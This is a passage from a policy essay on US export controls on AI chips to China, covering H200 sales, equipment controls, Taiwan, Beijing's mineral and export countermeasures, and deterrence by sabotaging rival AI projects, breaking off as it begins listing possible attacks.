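Supporters of the controls have at least three aims, which they often discuss without distinguishing them. The narrowest, and the government's official reason, is to keep chips out of weapons and military computing. Amodei writes that the goal is to prevent "military dominance", not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

Others want the United States to stay ahead in AI generally, including in commerce. Sullivan made this case in September 2022, a few weeks before the first controls. He said the government had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible". Chhabra used almost the same words before the Senate three years later.

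The remaining aim is to give the leading country time to make AI safe. Amodei told Schneider that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead.

### What each goal implies for the H200

Someone who only wants to deny chips to the Chinese military could accept H200 sales to civilian companies, and the January 2026 rule tries to separate the two by excluding military users. But American officials can't track chips once they are in China. Phillips-Robins thinks it matters little which customers Washington approves, because the chips will change hands. Pottinger, in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, a chapter of the 2023 Hoover Institution study, adds that Beijing can require any company to serve the military in secret. At times, he reports, the Bureau of Industry and Security had only two officers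 to check on end users in China. If screening fails, keeping chips from the military requires banning sales to civilian companies too. Even that may not be enough, since running a trained model for a military task can take only a few dozen chips, which smugglers can supply.

A general American lead depends more on how many chips China buys than on who buys them. The Institute for Progress estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide because the result depends on Chinese demand and on how much American developers use a faster, less precise arithmetic that the H200 can't do. The estimate also leaves out chips made before 2026. Still, it explains why Phillips-Robins could accept sales of a couple of hundred thousand H200s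 but not several million.

McGuire would rather sell China none. He calculates that three million H200s would at least triple the computing power China could add in a year, enough for Chinese companies to build data centres abroad and compete with American cloud providers. The H200 is an older chip, but that wouldn't limit buyers much because they can link many of them together. The Institute for Progress estimates that a Chinese developer could match the best American training clusters with H200s for about 50 percent more money.

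If the aim is to buy time, the important question is how soon a Chinese developer could train a model as good as the best American one. A hundred thousand H200s in one developer's cluster would then be more worrying than the same number spread over a hundred online shops, and a sensible rule would limit the size of clusters as well as total sales. Renting chips to Chinese developers also looks less dangerous than selling to them. Amodei told Schneider that Chinese use of Western data centres was "of less immediate concern" because the owner can cut off access at once, although he wanted it stopped eventually, at least on a large scale. Someone who wants the largest possible lead has no reason to treat renting as less urgent, since the customer keeps any model it has trained.

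How many chips China gets has depended on Beijing as well as Washington. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January rule could allow up to a million chips. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If Beijing lets them in, China will get about three times as many as Phillips-Robins thought tolerable.

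### Whether a lead buys safety

Amodei argues that nobody can slow down without a lead, though a lead does nothing for safety if the leader uses all of it to go faster. Opponents of American AI laws argue that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down, and Amodei told Schneider that this is "absolutely correct". Chip controls can help the United States stay ahead by holding China back, without the loss of time for care that comes from speeding up. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

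This makes a lead over China necessary for caution, but not sufficient. An American company that paused for six months would first lose ground to other American companies, whatever China did. Amodei's solution is that a US law can bind all of these companies at once, whereas no law can bind both countries. The lead is therefore useful for safety only if Congress, or the companies acting together, decide to use it to slow down.

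The lead also has to be long enough to allow for a pause. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were "at least several months ahead", so a six-month pause might use up the whole advantage. The company wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, but in the future it hopes for, the lead is still growing in 2028. It makes three recommendations, none of which is to slow down: tighten controls, stop Chinese developers from copying American models, and export American AI. This is closer to Sullivan's goal than to the bargain Amodei described to Schneider, although Anthropic does say that the lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. In June 2026 Amodei listed chip controls among measures that "preserve optionality" and "are not enough". That seems about right, because the controls may keep open the option to slow down, but the value of that option depends on someone being willing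 to use it.

### Pottinger's proposal: restrict the tools

Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, worries more about the machines that make chips than about the chips themselves. He compares chips to oil and writes that the main goal is to keep China "from becoming OPEC", a supplier dominant enough to cut off everyone else. Cutting off China's own supply matters less to him. He calls this a "jet-engine strategy", presumably because China builds airliners but still buys foreign engines for them.

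China's toolmakers also depend on foreign parts. Naura, the largest, has bought components from American firms such as MKS Instruments and Japanese firms such as Kyocera. These toolmakers need specialised power supplies, vacuum systems and the electrostatic plates that hold a wafer in place. Pottinger suggests restricting such parts so that China can't build its own machines and has to keep relying on foreign ones.

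He would also extend the controls to equipment for older chips, up to 28 nanometres, because cars, power storage and weapons use these chips and subsidised Chinese factories could drive other producers out of business. The Dutch could help without a formal ban if ASML served its customers outside China first. Phillips-Robins reports that the House Select Committee on China has gone further, recommending an end to all sales to China of immersion machines, the most capable deep-ultraviolet type.

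Chhabra agrees that equipment gives the United States its "most durable leverage", because smugglers can move finished chips much more easily than a full set of factory tools. But the proposal would cost American and allied companies sales and might slow chip technology worldwide. Pottinger himself expects export controls to delay China rather than stop it. Phillips-Robins warns that selling H200s weakens the American case for asking the Netherlands and Japan to give up business.

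Pottinger's reasoning doesn't by itself rule out selling H200s to civilian buyers. China would have more to lose from a war if it were importing its chips than if it were already going without them.

### Taiwan

Supporters of denial don't think the controls give Beijing its reason to attack Taiwan. China claimed the island long before AI mattered, and Pottinger considers chips "unlikely to be a primary factor" in a decision to invade. But he thinks the controls can make success look less likely. He describes an attack as an act of optimism by Xi, who would have to believe both that war would gain him more than peace and that China could withstand the consequences. Continued dependence on foreign chips and tools would make the second belief harder to hold.

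The controls might also weaken the Chinese military directly. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that the military is seeking Nvidia chips, and that many American commanders believe Xi wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, whether or not he intends to do so. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Fewer chips should mean fewer and worse systems of this kind. It is uncertain how much that would reduce the chance of a successful invasion, because landing an army depends mostly on ships, missiles and aircraft. Chhabra puts China's shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times America's.

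Pottinger's account also assumes that governments start wars because they are confident. A government that fears falling permanently behind may attack without much confidence.

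## The case for selling chips to China

Two separate arguments favour selling AI chips to China, and people who accept one may reject the other. The commercial argument is that sales keep Chinese developers on American technology and so help the United States stay ahead. Its best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. The security argument is that cutting China off gives it more to fear from the United States and less to lose in a war. The hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin made a version of this argument within weeks of the first controls in 2022.

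### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

Huang explained his view to members of the House of Representatives on 1 December 2026, in a statement that CBS News published as *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. Like many supporters of the controls, he wants America to win the AI race, and he accepts that national security must rule out some sales. But he thinks keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a "protected home market" where it can grow, improve its chips and then sell them to the rest of the world. He compares this to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier while the United States had no comparable company.

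Part of the argument is about software. Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's software platform, and a developer who switches to Huawei's Ascend chips has to adapt and retest a lot of code. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* points out that the H200 supports CUDA and most Chinese chips don't. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips therefore have a good reason to stay with them, which leaves Huawei with fewer users to find faults in its software.

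The other part of the case is about money. Dossier's *Jensen Huang is a patriot*, an opinion piece from December 2026, calls the strategy "revenue denial": if Nvidia wins an order, Huawei can't spend the proceeds on its next chip. In July 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended H20 sales on the same grounds, saying he saw no sense in handing Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for it with a weaker chip. Tom's Hardware reports that officials later reasoned similarly about the H200, hoping that selling it would slow China's push for independence while Nvidia's newer chips remained unavailable to China.

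President Trump gave simpler reasons when he announced the H200 sales in December 2025. He said they would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, and he complained that the Biden administration had made companies design degraded products that nobody wanted. These reasons would justify selling China almost anything, and they don't depend on what happens to Huawei.

Advocates also say Chinese revenue pays for American research. This is probably the weakest part of the argument, at least for Nvidia. In the year to January 2025, the company spent about $13 billion on research and made a net profit of about $73 billion, so it could have doubled its research budget without selling more chips to China. The money might matter more to AMD, whose profits are far smaller.

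Nvidia's profits also make Huang a poor judge of the question, according to his critics. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he complained in 2025 that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". Brown, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*, quotes a critic who doesn't blame him for wanting the sales but wouldn't ask him for "objective advice" about them. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lobbying to kill chip restrictions in the previous year's defence bill. She added that Trump apparently owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

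Huang's credibility had already suffered. He resigned in November 2026 over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later at Trump's urging. Huang says he never believed she was a spy and doesn't believe he gave her confidential information. But he told the senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

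Nvidia's sales to China hurt Huawei only when they replace Huawei orders, but Nvidia earns the same from chips that simply add to China's total computing power. Its financial interest therefore suggests checking most carefully whether its sales would replace Huawei's. That interest doesn't make its argument wrong, and Anthropic has a financial interest on the other side.

### If Beijing protects Huawei anyway

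The main objection to the commercial argument is that the Chinese government wants its own chip industry whatever Washington sells, and can make sure that Huawei has customers. It discouraged state-backed buyers from using the H20 in August 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports that many cancelled their contracts. Tom's Hardware also reports that in December 2025 regulators considered letting companies import H200s only if they also invested in Chinese chips. Under such a rule, Nvidia's sales would bring Huawei orders rather than take them away. China could use American chips to meet demand while its own factories expanded, then restrict imports further.

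Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors. When Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) linked the decision to Beijing's import restrictions, though Nvidia gave no reason.

Huawei may already be able to sell every chip it can make. If so, selling an H200 to Alibaba does not reduce Huawei's revenue, and China ends up with more chips. US sales would cut into that revenue only once Huawei had spare capacity.

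Dossier responds to the point about subsidies by arguing that making a competitor rely on the state is different from "voluntarily handing it to paying customers". The argument has some merit. Subsidies cost Beijing money it could spend elsewhere, and a company that chooses its supplier freely is likely to be more demanding than one that buys what officials recommend. Chinese companies also still want Nvidia's chips. A manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud told Reuters in December 2025 that leading Chinese models were still trained on them, and that he expected large purchases "in a low key manner". Washington later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Mediafax, citing Reuters.

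The sales that followed were modest. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in its last quarter of shipments is equivalent to $9.6 billion a year, less than a fifth of the market that Huang had described. Sales of that size might slow Huawei a little, but they are far from enough to make China dependent.

Chinese buyers will also depend on American chips only if they trust the supply, and Washington's reversals over the H20 have given them little reason to. Huang told the House that American leadership in AI infrastructure strengthens the government's "ability to shape who can access the most advanced technology". That ability appeals to Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to fund Huawei's next chip. Dossier offers rare earths as a model, since China gained its power over that market by supplying everyone. But the United States is now trying to escape its dependence on Chinese rare earths, and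 China would probably do the same with American chips.

Chip sales would be more likely to create lasting dependence if China couldn't build good alternatives, so a government could combine sales with the tighter equipment controls that Pottinger proposes. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Senate committee in June 2026 that the equipment controls were crucial to keeping America's lead.

### Older chips in limited numbers

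One compromise between a ban and free trade is to sell approved Chinese buyers limited numbers of chips that are at least a generation old. The January 2026 rule on the H200 follows this approach. The H200 is from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell. It is now two generations behind the leading Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

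Huang seems to have moved towards the compromise. In December 2025 he wanted American companies to offer China the most competitive chips possible, as long as Americans got "the best and the most and first", according to crypto.news. Nvidia also asked for permission to sell Blackwells, but the administration never gave it. Sinocism's *Kim visit ends; PBoC on AI financing; Nvidia-gate* reports that a year later he was telling senators Nvidia should be able to sell previous-generation chips.

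Trump would allow China to buy more advanced chips as newer ones are developed. In an interview from Shenzhen in November 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*, he called the chips sold so far "semi-obsolete" and said that Nvidia could sell Blackwells in two or three years "because they'll have something else". His term ends in January 2029, so the decision might fall to his successor.

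How much the compromise holds China back depends on how many old chips can replace a new one. Take the B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000, and the H200 with 15,832:

36,000 / 15,832 ≈ 2.3

By this measure, about 2,270 H200s match 1,000 B200s, and the roughly 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong equal about 264,000 B200s. The table also includes the much weaker H20 and uses Nvidia's power ratings of 1,000 watts for the B200, 700 for the H200 and 400 for the H20.

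| | B200 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for 36 million TPP | 1,000 | about 2,270 | about 15,200 |
| Power drawn by the chips alone | 1.0 MW | 1.6 MW | 6.1 MW |
| Servers, at eight chips each | 125 | about 284 | about 1,900 |

Matching TPP leaves out several costs. H200s draw about 60 percent more power than B200s with the same total TPP, before cooling. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power costs roughly $400 a year for each B200 replaced, which is little compared with chip prices of tens of thousands of dollars. China also has electricity to spare. Power would be a much bigger obstacle with H20s, which need six times as much as B200s for the same TPP.

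The cost of networking is harder to estimate. During training, the chips in a cluster constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters. A cluster with more than twice as many chips needs more than twice as many network cards and far more cabling and switches, and it has more parts that can fail during a run. Each H200 also exchanges data with the other chips in its server at half the speed of a B200. The chips therefore spend more time waiting for data, and a developer would probably need more than 2.3 H200s per B200 to train a large model equally fast.

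The number of H200s needed to match one B200 also depends on the task. The B200 can calculate with 4-bit numbers twice as fast as with 8-bit ones, which leaves its TPP unchanged. The H200 has no 4-bit mode, so it takes about 4.5 H200s to match one B200 on work that tolerates the lower precision. When a model is generating answers and memory bandwidth limits its speed, about 1.7 H200s are enough.

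Selling China chips that are one generation old makes computing more expensive for it but doesn't prevent it from developing any particular AI model. Limiting the number of chips restricts China more than limiting sales to older ones. But a quota only helps if officials count chips by their performance and include those that China smuggles or rents.

Sinocism raises a different problem. Unreleased models trained on Blackwells have found weaknesses in some cryptographic systems, serious enough for the US National Security Agency to issue an advisory. Blackwells will still be able to produce such models in 2029, when Trump might let China buy the chips. A rolling limit can preserve America's lead, but it steadily raises what China can build. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether Washington mainly wants to stay ahead of China or to deny it certain capabilities altogether. Defenders of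 the compromise could answer that the United States would have had years to repair its own systems by 2029.

Congress may settle, for a while, whether Blackwell chips can be sold to China. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, have advanced the AI Overwatch Act, which is meant to stop those sales, into the final negotiations over the annual defence bill. Trump has helped them by saying he doesn't plan to allow the sales soon.

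### Denial as a reason for war

Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, argued in Singapore in November 2022 that by depriving China of chips, "we up the risk that they seize Taiwan". He said the new controls amounted to "playing with fire", and estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cost the United States 5 to 10 percent of its economic output. Nenni's *Ken Griffin warns U.S. faces 'immediate Great Depression'* reposts Fortune's report of the remarks.

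Taken literally, this means that China might invade Taiwan to get TSMC's chip factories. Commenters on the semiconductor forum where Nenni posted the report made a strong argument against this motive. They said the factories would be useless to a conqueror because they depend on foreign equipment, designs and customers.

Griffin's warning can also be read in a way that this reply does not refute. If China is already cut off from Taiwan's advanced chips, it has less to lose from a war, while the United States has as much to lose as before, so Beijing might even gain an advantage if the factories stopped. This reading assumes only that trade makes governments more cautious, which scholars dispute.

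Another security argument for selling chips is that a broad ban could make Beijing feel threatened. Beijing can see withholding only weapons technology as ordinary self-defence. But if Washington also withholds the chips that hospitals, carmakers and online shops use, Beijing may conclude that the aim is to keep China weak and that patience over Taiwan will gain it nothing. A broad ban also leaves Washington with less to threaten in a crisis, because it can't cut off sales it has already stopped.

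Chinese officials do talk in these terms. On 12 November 2026, a foreign ministry spokeswoman called American spying allegations a pretext for a "technological blockade" (quoted in alimcforever, 2026, *Nvidia, China and the Weaponisation of "National Security"*). But Washington was still allowing H200 sales at the time, so limited sales evidently hadn't ended the complaint. Such statements also don't make clear what Chinese leaders believe in private. Griffin said only that "you can argue" the point, and he offered no evidence about how Beijing makes decisions. China has not attacked Taiwan in the four years since the controls began, but this shows only that the controls did not provoke a quick war.

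The commercial argument can also undermine the security argument. Sales can reassure Beijing only if it believes that Washington accepts China's development. Yet Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025, when explaining the H20 sales, that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. A Chinese official who hears that a sale is meant to deprive Huawei of customers has little reason to feel less contained. Someone who mainly wants to avoid war would therefore sell on steady, predictable terms and would not mind much if Huawei prospered too.

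US policy is moving away from both arguments. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new American chip curbs among the strains on the fragile US-China détente. Sinocism predicts that the controls will tighten materially and that China will respond, though probably not seriously before Xi meets Trump in Miami.

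## The Chinese government's case

The Chinese government says that Washington uses chip controls to hold back China's development and that national security is only a pretext. In November 2026, a day after the United States released its rule on rented chips, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's usual term for American law applied to companies in other countries. *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that he also accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between China and third countries. That is a fair description, since a Malaysian data centre may now need American permission to serve a Chinese customer.

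China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists" and said the new US rule on AI chips violated understandings between Xi and Trump, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. Because the bargain was tacit, outsiders can't easily judge who broke it, and American officials have their own complaint that Chinese magnets arrive too slowly.

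Beijing calls Taiwan an internal matter and keeps it out of this argument. Neither ministry is reported to have mentioned the island when it attacked the chip rule. Xi raised Taiwan separately when he met Trump in Shenzhen two days later. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi urged Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan and Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Chinese leaders may still connect the two issues privately. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything else "other than maybe Taiwan".

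### Needing fewer foreign chips

China's practical response to the controls is to make its own chips. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies. The government was funding domestic chipmaking long before the American controls. It set up its main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 and added a third round of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024.

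Chinese officials are drafting plans for a national network of data centres that would cost about 2 trillion yuan over five years, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*. Government bonds and state investment funds would supply most of the money, and state companies such as China Mobile would run most of the centres. Domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, which would create demand for Chinese chips.

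Beijing has also restricted companies' purchases of foreign AI chips. LB.ua's *Китай зобов’язав компанії з держфінансуванням у сфері дата-центрів відмовитися від іноземних чипів* (2025) relays a Reuters report that state-funded data centres less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign AI chips or cancel their orders, while officials would review more advanced projects case by case. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) adds that Beijing had barred its biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. The policy has not been absolute, since Nvidia later sold China billions of dollars' worth of H200-generation chips.

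Beijing objects to Washington deciding what China may have, so it protests against losing access to chips even though it discourages its own companies from buying them.

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported a proposal that would go further. According to *China weighs blocking the West from its best AI* (Tanna, 2026), the commerce ministry asked companies about stopping overseas chipmakers, including TSMC, from producing advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance. The Council on Foreign Relations takes this as a sign that Beijing doesn't want Taiwan for its chip factories, because cutting Chinese companies off from those factories would work against that aim.

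The proposal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ministry was still collecting opinions and Beijing would give up little. American rules already keep TSMC from making the most capable Chinese AI designs without a licence. In October 2026 the ministry published a draft list of export-controlled technologies that includes 23 in AI, including chip designs, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A foundry needs the design to make a chip, so controls on designs could have much the same effect as the reported ban.

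### Minerals as leverage

China has chokepoints of its own. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to American government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also dominates rare earth processing. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in magnets, motors and missile guidance.

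The government turned this position into a system of controls over about two years. Between August 2023 and September 2024 it began requiring export licences for gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into semiconductors, fibre-optic cables and ammunition (Evertiq, *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US*, 2025). A licence requirement lets officials see who is buying and delay or refuse a shipment without announcing a ban.

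In December 2024, a day after the new American controls on high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of the three metals to the United States. It also banned exports of all "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. In April 2025, after Trump announced his worldwide tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets made from them.

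The controls of 9 October 2025 also covered trade between other countries. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, or if the maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology. A German firm that put ten cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium into a €100 magnet would have needed a licence to export it to the United States. Beijing would have reviewed applications case by case for materials used to make logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, or to develop AI with potential military uses.

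This closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, though the 0.1 percent threshold was far lower than the usual American one of 25 percent. Beijing was claiming a kind of jurisdiction that it condemns Washington for claiming. The commerce ministry called its measures necessary and defensive, said that export controls were not a ban, and predicted a "very limited" effect on supply chains, according to Glavnoe.in.ua's *Китай закликає США відмовитися від тарифних погроз і повернутися до переговорів*. The timing gives the word "defensive" some support, because Washington had extended its Entity List restrictions to listed companies' subsidiaries ten days earlier.

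Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff and controls on critical software. He and Xi then agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025) reports that, in the main exchange, Washington postponed the rule on subsidiaries and Beijing postponed its October controls, both for a year. Beijing also suspended the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and both governments lowered tariffs.

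The truce left much of the Chinese system in place:

| Chinese control | Introduced | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium, germanium and antimony | August 2023 to September 2024 | in force |
| Ban on exporting these metals to the United States | December 2024 | suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | December 2024 | in force |
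| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | in force |
| Licences for foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's export licences can hurt foreign buyers even during a truce. Yttrium, which protects the blades of gas turbines and aircraft engines, is one of the seven rare earths that China placed under licence in April 2025. China's exports of yttrium oxide have fallen to about two-fifths of their 2023–24 average, according to UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions*. Japan received 4,000 kilograms in September 2026, down from 51,000 a year earlier, and yttrium costs about 125 times as much in Europe as in China. Japan has been in a dispute with Beijing since its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan in 2025, but the trade figures alone can't show that officials held back shipments for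 that reason.

### What Beijing did in November 2026

The suspension of the metals ban was due to expire on 27 November 2026, eleven days after Washington released its new chip rule. Beijing could have retaliated by doing nothing. On 24 November, however, the commerce ministry extended the suspension by two months. (It had extended the pause on the October 2025 controls on 9 November, before the American rule came out, so that decision says nothing about its reaction.)

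In *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, a researcher at a Chinese government institute says the extension showed "continued goodwill". Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund views it less favorably in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), noting that it lasts only two months and ends at about the same time as the tariff deal. Beijing also had reason to wait, because Xi was to meet Trump again in Miami in December. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg in a report carried by NDTV that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that reimposing the rare-earth controls would end the truce.

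Beijing came closest to retaliating on 30 November, when it announced that exports of certain legged robots would need a licence from 29 December. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives the official reason, that such robots can do military reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The announcement doesn't mention chips, and Bloomberg called the move a tit-for-tat response to American restrictions on foreign robots in July, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). The controls may hurt Chinese companies first. The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) reports that the robot maker Unitree earns more than 40 percent of its revenue abroad and that its shares fell 8 percent.

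This was a mild response to a serious loss. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. The restraint suggests Beijing valued the truce more than responding more strongly right away, but it may have only postponed a stronger response. Both suspensions expire in January, and Washington has since announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

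### Governing AI through international bodies

Xi presented Beijing's view of AI governance on 17 July 2026 in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*. He said AI must always remain under human control and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. He added that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve safeguards against losing control of it. In the same passage, he asked countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security too far in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, an obvious reference to the United States.

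Xi also celebrated the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement the day before the speech. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that works to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that it is outside the UN system, although Xi's speech calls for a major UN role. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023.

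The named founders include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia, but only China has a leading AI developer. Indonesia and Brazil are also founders, and both are among the five countries singled out by the American rule on rented chips, so they may be receptive to Beijing's complaint about coercion. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised AI centres with regional groups such as the African Union. These offers help countries that fear being left behind, but they would do little to restrain a developer of dangerous models. Xinhua's accounts of the founding agreement mention neither limits on models nor inspections.

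Three months after Xi praised open-source AI, the commerce ministry proposed a draft export list with controls on the parameters and source code of the most advanced Chinese models. The controls would apply to models that are trained on what Chinese law defines as "important data" and that either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The ministry argued that criminals or hostile groups could use such models against critical infrastructure, an argument American officials could also make for their own controls.

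Some Chinese experts are less confident than their government. After the Shenzhen summit, which Beijing called "positive and constructive", Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that the summit would not change America's choice to compete and that China should not "harbor excessive illusions". Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, conceded in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last "for quite some time", and named advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. Jia Qingguo of Peking University made a more basic criticism in 2022, though not about chips. He argued that a country pursuing absolute security can become less secure because the burden grows unbearable.

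Some Chinese scientists have asked for more on AI safety than their government has. In 2024 several of them, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in calling for specific red lines, such as a ban on AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval.

### What Chinese leaders believe about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. If Chinese leaders expect it soon, and think the first country to build it will dominate the others, they have much more reason to fear American chip controls. Their public statements don't settle whether they believe this. Xi asked in Shanghai how people should live with machines that begin to think, but he never mentioned AGI. He spent more time on AI as a source of growth and on its use in industry. He was also speaking to foreign guests, and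 *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, notes that officials used careful language on stage.

Spending is somewhat better evidence. The planned data-centre network would cost about $59 billion a year, while the largest American technology companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. Beijing also let some 600,000 H200s sit in Hong Kong. A government that expected AGI within two years and believed chips would decide who got it first would probably have behaved differently. But the Chinese figure leaves out private companies such as Alibaba, and building costs less in China. China's leaders might also expect AGI soon but consider dependence on American chips the greater danger.

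There is more direct evidence of a narrower fear, that the United States could use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, against Chinese interests. Two sources told Reuters that Chinese officials have this worry, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Mythos already exists, so the worry doesn't require a belief in AGI. In his speech, Xi compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which all took decades to transform economies. He may privately expect AI to move much faster, but he had little reason to say so to foreign leaders.

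## Deterrence by sabotage and the risk of preventive attack

Supporters of chip controls want the United States to keep a long lead in AI, but a lead that looks decisive may give the trailing country a reason to destroy it. In a *preventive* attack, a country strikes because it expects to be weaker later, even though no enemy attack is imminent. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a standard example. In a race for advanced AI, China might attack if it were falling hopelessly behind, or the United States might attack if China were about to overtake it.

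### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. In their view, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can already expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which an attacker could expect its own destruction.

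The argument for deterrence by sabotage concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If Beijing saw an American company getting close to building it, Beijing would have reason to want the project to fail. The Americans might be able to disarm China if they kept control of the system, and the system might threaten everyone, including China, if they lost control of it. Washington would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

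Hendrycks and colleagues also assume that stopping a project is fairly easy. A large training run needs power, cooling, staff and thousands of working chips, and an attacker only has to disrupt one of them. If both governments understand this, neither should start a project that it expects the other to wreck.

The possible attacks form a ladder:
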